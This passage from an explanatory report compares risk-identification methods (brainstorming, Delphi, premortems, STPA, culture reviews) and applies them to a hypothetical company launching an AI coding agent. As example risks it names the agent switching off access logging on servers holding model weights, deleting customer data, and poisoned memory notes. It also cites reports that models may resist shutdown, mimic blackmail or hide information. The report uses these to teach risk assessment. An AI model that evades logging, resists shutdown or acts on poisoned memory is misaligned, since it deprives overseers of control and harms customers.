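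He advises developers to stop using the overall feeling as a guide and instead estimate the effort for a project without problems, add the expected effect of each risk they identify, and then add an allowance for risks that nobody has identified. Before it launches its agent, Larkfield could similarly judge each risk separately and ask how much harm an unlisted one could do. The clinic's figures suggest that this allowance should not be small, because about 80 of an estimated 190 risks were on neither list even after two teams had used different techniques.

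## Whether groups or individuals list more risks

Both of the clinic's teams made their lists by talking around a table, one person speaking at a time, as experts without a procedure usually do. Psychologists have studied how this affects what a group lists since Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in the 1950s. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

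To test whether groups or individuals list more ideas, researchers compare a real group with a nominal group, whose members list ideas alone. The researchers then pool the individual lists and count duplicates once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, tabulated 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used two-person groups.

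### Why groups fall behind

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen, Germany, to find out why. They considered three explanations. People in a group may leave the work to others (free riding), fear what others will think of their ideas, or lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak (production blocking).

The first experiment tested the effect of free riding. Forty-eight schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either in real groups of four or alone, as members of nominal groups. The researchers told some boys that they would assess each person's ideas separately and others that they would pool the ideas, which makes it easier to coast. Real groups averaged 32 ideas when members expected individual assessment and 24 when they expected pooling. Nominal groups averaged 84 and 65. Free riding may therefore have reduced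 the number of ideas, but talking in a group reduced it far more. The ideas were about equally good on average, so nominal groups also had more good ones (9.5 per group against 2.5).

In the second experiment, 36 students worked alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that students in psychology classes would later watch a video of them. These students averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students without an audience, so fear of judgement can cut a list nearly in half. In the third experiment, with 64 students, Diehl and Stroebe tested whether this fear explains why real groups do worse than nominal ones. If it did, nominal groups under the same threat should have done about as badly as real groups, but they averaged 72 ideas and real groups 38. The experiment had only 16 groups across eight conditions, however, so it could easily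 have missed a moderate effect.

For the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of lights that showed when one of the other three was speaking. Some had to wait until the lights went off before speaking. Others saw the same lights but could ignore them. All had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
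|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

People who had to wait produced about half as many ideas, even when they couldn't hear anyone else, so other people's remarks probably didn't distract or intimidate them. The real groups also had time to spare, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory and can't develop new ones while they wait to say them. They also suggest that someone alone in a room feels obliged to keep going, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

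Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference was large and fits the earlier studies. At Larkfield, five people writing alone for 15 minutes use the same staff time as five people talking for 15 minutes, and will probably produce a longer list.

### The dispute over the explanation

In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed that real groups produce fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. The researchers argued that social explanations, such as anxiety in front of others, fit this pattern much better than production blocking does.

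Stroebe and Diehl replied that the meta-analysis couldn't support this conclusion. Members of real groups always take turns and members of nominal groups never do, so comparing studies can show what makes the loss larger or smaller, but not what it would be without turn-taking. Their reply is convincing because the experiment with the lights varied turn-taking directly. The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, since writing in private helps whether people fall silent because they are anxious or because they are waiting.

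Anxiety probably matters more in a company than in these experiments, where the other group members were fellow students under instructions not to criticise. At Larkfield, the head of security may be in the room and may decide who gets promoted. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told some people that everyone else in their group had done this kind of task before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members reported more reluctance to speak. Diehl and Stroebe think that people may instead have felt unneeded among experts. Either explanation suggests that a new engineer may offer fewer ideas in a meeting with the company's most senior researchers.

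### What the number of ideas reveals

The brainstorming experiments count how many different ideas people list in a few minutes on a topic the researchers chose, such as ways to reduce unemployment. Nobody can check whether such a list is complete. The count measures what share of their possible ideas people write down, which is useful if a company's staff know about dangers they never bring up, but it gives no information about dangers that none of them knows about.

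The evidence linking more ideas to better ones also applies only indirectly to risks. In the first experiment, the number of good ideas rose closely with the total number (a correlation of 0.82), but raters counted an idea as good if they found it original and feasible. This is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for judging whether a risk is plausible.

Meetings can also combine what different people know, an advantage that these experiments were unlikely to detect. The participants were students from one school or one psychology department, so they had much the same knowledge. In Larkfield's logging risk, each team believes the other has approved a change. That belief looks harmless on its own, so an engineer writing alone would have no reason to list it. People from the two teams can notice the problem when they hear each other describe the process.

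*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), which surveys three decades of this research, gives some support to the idea that contact with others helps. Waiting for a turn interferes with thinking, but other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, so exchanging ideas without waiting could improve a list. The survey also reports that people who explore one category of ideas in depth have more original ideas. When people pick their best ideas, however, they prefer feasible ones to original ones, so a Larkfield meeting that cuts 60 risks to 20 might drop the most unusual ones first.

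### Meetings with a lot of evidence

A team that assesses an AI model may already have test results, logs and reports on earlier versions. McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of situation in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*. Their participants had to work out a hidden rule from evidence that built up over a series of trials, and some of them brainstormed possible rules early or late in the task. Nominal groups of four did better than real groups of four, but this advantage shrank when the brainstorming came late and there was a lot of evidence to consider.

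This qualification matters because a model assessment resembles the late stage more than the early one, though only partly. Evidence about a hidden rule eliminates wrong answers until few remain, which leaves less to gain from a long list, but a model test seldom eliminates a risk. Even if Larkfield's agent left the logs alone in 50 test runs, it might switch them off in the next one, so the risk belongs on the list.

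McGlynn and colleagues also found that real groups produced more correct rules when they brainstormed early rather than late. Larkfield's staff could therefore write a first list before they read the test results and add to it afterwards. Members of both real and nominal groups believed that group brainstorming was more effective, which again did not match the results.

### Typing instead of talking

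In electronic brainstorming, everyone types ideas at the same time and sees what the others have typed, so nobody has to wait and people can still build on each other's ideas. In theory this should beat both talking and working alone, but *Electronic Brainstorming*, an examination of earlier experiments, found only weak evidence that it beats working alone. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, agreed about small groups, which they thought would do as well or better with separate lists, but argued that typing together has clear benefits for large groups. Pinsonneault, Barki and colleagues took "large" to mean nine or more people and replied that neither theory nor evidence justified the claim about large groups.

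So a shared document would be a poor substitute for private lists in a workshop of five. It might be worth trying if Larkfield wanted ideas from 30 engineers at once, since somebody would otherwise have to merge 30 separate lists with many duplicates.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires. A coordinator sends the same question to each expert, who answers alone. The coordinator merges the answers, removes the names and sends the result back, and the experts revise or add to their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. For example, an engineer at Larkfield might write in the first round that the agent keeps notes between projects. In the second round, a security specialist could add that somebody might plant a false note. Neither would know who the other was, so a junior employee's idea would get the same consideration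 as a director's.

The first round of Delphi is a nominal group, so the brainstorming evidence supports it directly. Support for the later rounds is weaker. Researchers have mostly tested Delphi on forecasts and numerical estimates, where they can compare the final answer with the truth. Convergence is useful for those tasks because it brings extreme guesses closer to the middle. It can do harm in risk identification, where the item that only one expert mentioned may be the most valuable. A company that uses Delphi to list risks should therefore use the later rounds to add risks but not to remove them. The method is also slow, since each round ends only when the last person replies, and Larkfield may release a new version of its agent in the meantime.

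### The premortem

Gary Klein proposed the premortem as a way to get people to voice doubts about a plan. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down reasons for the failure, and they then take turns reading out one reason at a time. In *Performing a project premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a military software project whose developers had built a powerful shortcut but been reluctant to mention it. The shortcut came up only after a colleague who had been silent until then said in a premortem that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

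In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins revisits this experiment in *The premortem* because it is the source of the best-known number about the technique. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%, which is misleading because the experiment only measured how many reasons people listed. Most findings on brainstorming are also about the number of ideas.

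Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. According to Collins, they had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. This is useful given Jørgensen's finding that people with longer lists of risks tend to feel more confident, but it doesn't show that the students found more problems.

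The most relevant test is Gallop's, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*. Collins describes how 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the severe, hard-to-predict risks that people in the real project behind the scenario had missed. This task is much closer to Larkfield's problem than coming up with ideas about unemployment is. But a premortem combines private writing with the assumption of failure, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

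Premortems have also been used on real projects. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by a group of contractors at American nuclear facilities, covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site that produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in about three hours. Of the 425 risks in project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems, and later reviews of each part of the project found the other 112, with about the same proportion of serious risks. Because the premortem came first, it was credited with every obvious risk, so the 74% doesn't measure its coverage, and a review held first might have found as large a share. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found additional risks because the reviewers knew more about the project by then, or because their guide lists and risk topics helped.

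A premortem can also lead people to blame outside causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, but also more likely to attribute a future failure to things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. If Larkfield's team imagines that the agent has deleted a customer's data, it may write "a supplier's software had a bug" more readily than "we skipped the review to meet the launch date". However, the participants were individuals explaining their own results, and a colleague from another team may be willing to mention the skipped review.

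Whether people should do a premortem together or alone is still unclear. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared the two with 43 students and found no significant difference in the students' confidence in a plan or their understanding of it. They took this as a sign that working as a group does no harm. But they did not compare how many reasons the students listed, so their result does not affect the brainstorming evidence.

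### Private lists, then pooling, then discussion

Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people first develop ideas alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Larkfield could do this for its coding agent in an afternoon, with five people who do different jobs and one unconnected to the project. EFCOG calls the sixth person a "wild card" and values them for challenging the status quo.

1. **Private lists.** The facilitator explains what the agent will do and says that a year from now it has caused a disaster. Everyone writes down causes in silence, including at least one that their own team could have prevented. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing. Participants then read the test results and add to their lists.
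2. **Pooling.** Each person reads out one risk at a time until the lists run out, and the facilitator writes all of them down. If the head of security is present, she goes last. If people seem afraid to speak, the facilitator collects the lists and reads them out without names.
3. **Discussion.** The group looks for risks that nobody could have listed alone, mainly by asking what each team expects the others to do. It merges duplicates but doesn't delete a risk for being unlikely, because that judgement belongs to the analysis stage.

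A SWIFT workshop can use the same order. After each "what if" question, everyone writes down answers for a minute before anyone speaks. Nobody appears to have tested how many more risks this would find.

The method line in the register should record whether each risk came from a private list or from the discussion. Larkfield can shorten the discussion if it adds almost nothing over several launches, but should give it more of the afternoon if it keeps turning up risks that fall between two teams, like the logging problem.

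## Whether any technique finds risks in company culture and risk appetite

Workshop participants can find a risk that falls between two teams if both teams take part. They are much less likely to list a risk that comes from the people who called the workshop. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive has promised customers the coding agent by March, and the last manager who asked for a delay now runs a smaller team. All five participants know this, so they may well write down that the agent could delete a backup but leave out that nobody dares to postpone the launch.

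Some methods can find risks in company culture and risk appetite, but few of them appear on the usual lists of risk identification techniques. Most of the evidence for them comes from investigations of particular organisations rather than comparisons with other methods.

### Risk appetite, risk tolerance and acceptance criteria

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. Larkfield's directors might accept lost working hours and some public embarrassment for the chance to sell a coding agent early, but want almost no risk of losing the model weights.

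Risk tolerance is more specific than risk appetite. Stelling and colleagues define it as the maximum risk a company will accept, and want companies to state it as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, Larkfield's directors could accept at most a 1% chance per year that the agent switches off access logging on the servers that hold the weights.

Acceptance criteria are the tests staff apply to decide whether a risk is within the limit. Larkfield's testers might require the agent not to interfere with the logging in 500 test runs.

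The limit and the test can disagree without anyone noticing. If a system fails in none of *n* independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence), which for 500 runs is 0.6%. If staff give the agent 200 similar tasks in a year, the chance that it switches off the logging at least once could be as high as

1 − 0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The agent may be far safer than that, but Larkfield would need about 60,000 clean runs to show that it meets the 1% limit. Larkfield is taking extra risk that nobody chose, because the directors mistakenly think their limit is cautious and the testers mistakenly think they are enforcing it.

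Risk culture is the shared habits and attitudes that determine how people notice, report and act on risk. It affects whether staff apply the criteria honestly. A Larkfield tester who sees the agent touch the logging in run 312 might blame a glitch in the test machine and repeat the run. If his colleagues do the same, Larkfield will record 500 clean runs even if the agent touched the logging in some of them.

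### Why assessments of a product miss them

Companies choose their criteria during planning, so the people who later identify risks will usually treat the criteria as settled. A team that finds a new way for the agent to fail may go back and change the plan, but it has much less reason to ask whether 500 runs was a sensible number.

The process map causes a similar problem. At the London clinic, both teams missed risks outside the diagram. A map of the agent's work begins when the agent receives a task, so it leaves out the meeting where the chief executive fixed the launch date. Larkfield could also map the launch decision and ask "what if" questions about it. SWIFT and FMEA both allow this, but somebody senior would have to agree to it.

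Even with the right map, the participants belong to the culture they are assessing. If everyone at Larkfield approves changes without reading them, nobody there will find it strange. Private lists don't help much here, because they only protect people who have noticed a problem and are afraid to mention it. Staff who think the directors take too much risk may also be afraid to say so, because they would have to say it in a document that the directors will read, and perhaps in front of the person who decides their pay.

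### Whether culture and appetite belong in a risk register

Stelling and colleagues score risk culture under governance, together with audits and board oversight, rather than under risk identification. The EU Code of Practice also separates it from risk identification, placing it among the duties that assign responsibility for managing risk.

The best argument for this separation is independence. Larkfield's register belongs to staff who report to the chief executive. If they write "the chief executive puts launch dates before safety", she is the obvious owner of the entry, and she can ask them to reword it. An auditor who reports to the board can write the same sentence with less to fear. Risk appetite is also difficult to include because directors have the authority to decide how much risk the company takes. A safety team that lists their decision as a risk is disputing it, and a register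 is a poor place for that argument. Entries on culture, such as "people don't speak up", are also hard to close because no engineer can fix them quickly.

One argument for including company culture and risk appetite in risk identification is that the definition of a risk source is broad enough to cover pressure to launch. Koessler and Schuett suggest that competition between AI companies may be a particularly important source.

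A stronger reason is that culture can weaken several controls at once. Suppose two people check each Larkfield release, and in an ordinary launch each misses 5% of serious problems. In one launch out of five, the deadline is so close that both hurry, and each misses half. Averaged over all launches, each checker misses 14%. If the two checks were independent, both would miss the same problem 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). In fact both miss it 5.2% of the time, because both checkers do worse in the same launches. A risk register that lists each check but not the deadline would lead Larkfield to underestimate the risk by more than half.

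It is also unclear who would examine culture if the register left it out. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 AI companies 0% for internal audit. Anthropic's framework promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

The argument for independence is mainly about who should own and edit such entries, and a company can settle that without leaving them out. Larkfield could record the specific condition ("three committee members receive a bonus if the agent launches in March") and the event it could lead to, and name a non-executive director as the owner. A vague entry such as "poor safety culture" would probably achieve little wherever Larkfield put it.

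### STPA and the decision to hold a release

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the structured technique best suited to finding such conditions, because it examines decisions as well as equipment. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part failed. The spacecraft's landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them.

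*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Larkfield can apply these steps to its safety committee, five managers with the power to hold a release.

The team defines the purpose by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas call these conditions hazards, which is broader than the word's use for dangerous model capabilities. Larkfield wants to prevent serious harm to customers. One hazard is that customers use an agent with a serious unfixed fault (H1). Another is that customers have to keep using an old version that attackers know how to exploit (H2).

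The control structure is a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The committee can order the product team to hold a release, and the product team sends it test results. The chief executive appoints the committee, sets the launch date and can overrule a hold. Leveson and Thomas count the priorities managers assign as a form of control, so the launch date belongs on the diagram even though nobody issued it as an order. Drawing the diagram can reveal problems straight away. For instance, Larkfield's head of security can also hold a release, so the committee and the head of security may each assume that the other will do it.

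The team then asks four questions about the order to hold a release.

| Question | Unsafe decision at Larkfield | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be dangerous not to give the order? | The committee allows the release after tests have shown the agent switching off logging | H1 |
| Could it be dangerous to give it? | The committee holds an update that closes a security hole attackers are already using | H2 |
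| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The committee orders the hold after 50 "preview" customers have received the agent | H1 |
| Could it last too long or end too soon? | The committee lifts the hold on the promised launch date, before engineers have retested the fix | H1 |

Each entry describes the circumstances, because the same order can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. Larkfield should therefore list ending a hold early, even if it plans to monitor the agent closely after launch.

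Finally, the team works out how each unsafe decision could come about. The committee might lift a hold too soon because it relies on a summary written by the product team and believes that the engineers have finished. The hold may lapse unless the committee renews it every Friday. Or the members may know that the fix is untested but lift the hold anyway, because three of them receive a bonus if the agent launches in March and the chief executive replaced the last chair who insisted on a delay. The team also asks what would happen if the committee gave the right order and the product team ignored it, since Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not guarantee obedience.

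The bonus is some evidence of Larkfield's real risk appetite, and what happened to the last chair affects its culture. A worksheet on the agent's own work would not have covered either.

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are right, this applies only to decisions on the diagram. If the chief executive settles most launches in private conversations with the committee's chair, and nobody draws those conversations, checking for the four types won't reveal them. The claim doesn't cover causes either. When Leveson and Thomas discuss a company that manages risk badly, they list possible causes, such as a culture that emphasises positivity and pressure from management to downgrade risks on important projects. They then suggest a separate study to find out which causes apply. So Larkfield can use STPA to work out what to ask about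 its culture, but it needs interviews or records to get the answers.

The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods comes mainly from the people who developed and teach it. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found everything that FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods found, plus many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. They also say it identifies organisational risks much more effectively than the usual brainstorming by experienced employees, but give no figures. Their examples of organisational weaknesses, such as project managers who earn more for meeting schedules than for safety, are plausible, though the analysis they describe relies partly on staff interviews. Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" AI companies to use STPA, the weakest of their three grades of recommendation, and class it as a way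 to analyse risks, not to identify them.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas advise companies to write down the assumptions on which safety depends and watch for signs that one has stopped being true. This is a useful answer to the complaint that entries on culture can never be closed. Larkfield, for example, assumes that a committee member can vote for a hold without harming her career. It could check twice a year what happened to every member who voted for one.

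### Accident inquiries as case studies

Some of the most detailed accounts of organisational culture come from accident investigations. Investigators can read emails and question people under conditions an internal workshop can't match, and a company can use their findings in a case study.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report* (2003), concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights with pictures, and because the shuttles had always returned, managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue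 the requests. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The programme was also under pressure to meet a February 2004 date for a space station launch.

These findings rest on more than 200 formal interviews and a large collection of documents, so there is little doubt about what people at NASA did. How much their habits contributed to the accident is less certain, because the investigators knew the outcome and didn't study similar organisations that had the same habits but no accident.

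Larkfield could turn the report into questions. Which faults in the agent does everyone now regard as normal? Does somebody have to show the committee that the agent is safe, or that it is dangerous? The second question would probably produce an uncomfortable answer at many companies. But even with a case study, Larkfield's own staff would still have to answer it, which is difficult. NASA had an earlier example to learn from. Investigators criticised schedule pressure and weak safety oversight after the Challenger accident in 1986, but the Columbia board found many of the same problems 17 years later.

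### Anonymous surveys and interviews

Surveys can show how common an attitude is, which a workshop with five people can't. They also let people answer without their manager in the room.

Researchers have studied this most in workplace safety, where employees answer survey questions such as whether managers take safety seriously. Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later survey results better than survey results predicted later injuries. Survey answers may therefore partly reflect past accidents. That makes surveys less useful for rare disasters, because a company that has never had one may get excellent results. Leveson and Thomas also say that attempts to use general measures, including surveys of employees' beliefs, as early signs of accidents have not been particularly effective.

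People who distrust the company may not reply to a survey. Suppose 120 of Larkfield's 200 staff answer one, and 90% of them feel able to raise safety concerns. If only half of the other 80 feel the same, the figure for the whole company is 74%. Questions about events are probably more reliable than questions about feelings. If Larkfield asks, "In the past month, have you approved a change that you had not read?", it can also check the answers against its records.

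Interviews are better for finding out why people behave as they do, but they take more time and offer less anonymity. What people say also depends on the interviewer. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a study in which men and people with less education were less willing to challenge hospital staff than to ask them factual questions. Patients became more willing to challenge doctors and nurses when a doctor told them to. Although the study was of patients rather than employees, an interviewer at Larkfield could apply the same idea by bringing a written request from the chief executive to criticize her decisions.

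### Observation and FMEA in hospitals

The same review gives the clearest example of a structured technique finding problems in an organisation's culture. It covered 20 studies of risks around surgery, five of which used a version of FMEA. In one of those five, the team identified communication problems, understaffing and hierarchical barriers, which can stop junior staff from speaking up to senior ones. A worksheet on the steps of an operation would not obviously lead to any of these findings.

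However, the researchers in all five studies also observed staff at work, so it is unclear whether they found these problems through the worksheets or through observation. Two other studies give some reason to credit observation. In one, a team used observation, workplace interviews and photographs, but not FMEA, and listed hierarchical culture among the hazards in heart surgery. In the other, visiting colleagues who assessed heart operating rooms identified safety culture as a priority.

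Observation also picks up things that people don't report. In a study of 211 operations, safety observers recorded 65 departures from what should have happened per 100 operations. Staff recorded seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 in the electronic reporting system. The review doesn't give the number of the 65 that could have harmed a patient, so some of the difference may be trivial. A company that relies on staff reports would still see very little of what goes on.

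The reviewers conclude that direct observation may currently be the best of these methods for finding risks around surgery, although most of the studies gave little information about how reliable or practical their methods were.

Larkfield could ask an outside observer to spend two weeks with the engineers who approve the agent's changes. The observer might notice that reviewers spend an average of eleven seconds on each change, or that they apologise to the product team when they reject one. People behave better when they are watched, but they may struggle to keep that up for two weeks. The observer should also attend the safety committee, because watching only junior staff would mainly reveal junior staff's faults.

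### Bank supervisors' reviews of culture

Bank regulators have gone further than most in examining how senior people make decisions. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture about 15 years ago and hired organisational psychologists for the work. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes how the bank's staff survey and interview people, read documents and sit in on board meetings. They look at, for example, whether one person dominates the discussion and whether anybody disagrees.

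Australia's banking regulator set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank after the authorities accused the bank of breaking anti-money-laundering rules, including by reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits late. The *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) found that years of financial success had made the bank less alert. Senior people were complacent about non-financial risks and rarely challenged each other. The regulator then asked 36 other financial companies to assess themselves against the findings. In 2019 it reported that many of the weaknesses were not unique to Commonwealth Bank, and that some companies had known about theirs for a long time.

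The Australian case suggests that an outside review can prompt other companies to admit to problems they had left alone. But the inquiry began because of a scandal, so the reviewers already had a good idea that something was wrong. Nobody appears to have shown that banks whose culture a supervisor has reviewed go on to have fewer failures than similar banks. A bank also can't refuse access to a supervisor as easily as it can to a consultant. No regulator examines AI developers' board meetings in this way.

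### AI developers' published risk tolerance

Outsiders can learn a little about AI developers' risk appetite from their safety frameworks. All 12 companies scored below 25% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of how well they define their risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

No company gave both a severity and a probability for the risk it would tolerate. xAI, for example, set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not say how likely such an outcome would have to be before it stopped. None described a process for setting its tolerance, and Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds because it considered them exploratory. The companies have mostly published capability thresholds without the risk limits that those thresholds are meant to keep them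 within. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards.

Several companies also tie the acceptable level of risk to what their competitors do. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release by pointing to how little risk the release adds compared with competitors.

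The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, and stopping may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next day. But companies that respond to each other this way could lower their standards together. If two companies take turns accepting 10% more risk than the other, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten turns, even though each company's own risk assessments would show only a small increase each time.

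Criteria can also change around the time of a release. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the test results led xAI to remove the thresholds, and outsiders can't tell without an explanation from xAI.

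Anthropic did publish extensive reasons for its largest change. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People disagree about whether this was wise, but it was a change in risk appetite, and a team listing the ways a Claude model could fail would have had no reason to record it.

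Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promises that included regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Companies did better on protecting staff who speak up. Anthropic and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for measures such as anonymous reporting. All these scores are for written promises, and a company with an anonymous reporting channel may still have staff who are afraid to use it.

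### Anthropic's share prospectus and its risk report

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to tell investors what could go wrong, so it produced a second list of risks for a different purpose. Risk factors take up 93 of the public filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An earlier draft, which Reuters saw in September, had about 80 pages on them. Hindustan Times describes the draft's contents in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* and *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also cover the public filing.

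The table sets some of these risks beside the threat models in Anthropic's August risk report.

| Risk described to investors | Reported by | Related threat model in the risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Models could resist shutdown | CBS News | Misalignment |
| Models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place | Boston 25 News | Automated research and development |
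| Others could use the models to develop weapons | NDTV Profit | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Revenue depends on launching new models | Hindustan Times | None |
| The company must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety | Hindustan Times | None |
| Other developers may not adopt similar safety measures | NDTV Profit | None |

The last three rows concern the company and its market, not a model. Anthropic clearly knows about these pressures, so finding them did not require a better search. They appeared in the prospectus because securities law makes a company consider everything that could hurt its investors, while a threat model starts with a model or an attacker.

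Companies list risks generously in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so a long list doesn't show that anyone searched well. A prospectus also describes risks to the business. Dependence on new models is a problem for investors if the launches stop, but the public's worry is that the company will launch a model it should have held back. Someone has to rewrite the entry to describe the risk to the public before it is useful in a safety register.

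According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also says in the filing that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Anthropic did not say in the draft how much it spends on safety, although it has said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that investors were looking at "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

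Any developer that has sold shares could compare the two lists in an afternoon. Larkfield has no prospectus, but its finance director could write one page on what a six-month launch delay would do to the company, so that the safety committee knows how much pressure to expect.

### Staff concerns and the EU Code

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes how some employees saw their leaders' appetite for risk, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

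OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

None of the sources gave their names, and worried staff are more likely than contented staff to talk to a journalist. Two dozen sources can't show how many of the companies' thousands of staff agree with them. Still, they provide information about culture and risk appetite that does not come from the companies' leaders, and it concerns the most important decision, whether to train or release a model.

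The EU Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who raise concerns with the authorities. It also mentions anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. A company that ran such a survey honestly could find out how widespread the fears in Mills's article are. But the Code offers surveys only as an example, and the questions it suggests are about speaking up. A signatory could get a good result even if most of its staff thought its leaders were taking too much risk, if the survey didn't ask about that.

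## Whether evidence from other fields applies to AI developers

The experiments on finding risks and faults used pharmacists, students, programmers and project managers. None of them was looking for dangers in an advanced AI model, so AI developers have to judge how much of the evidence applies to their work.

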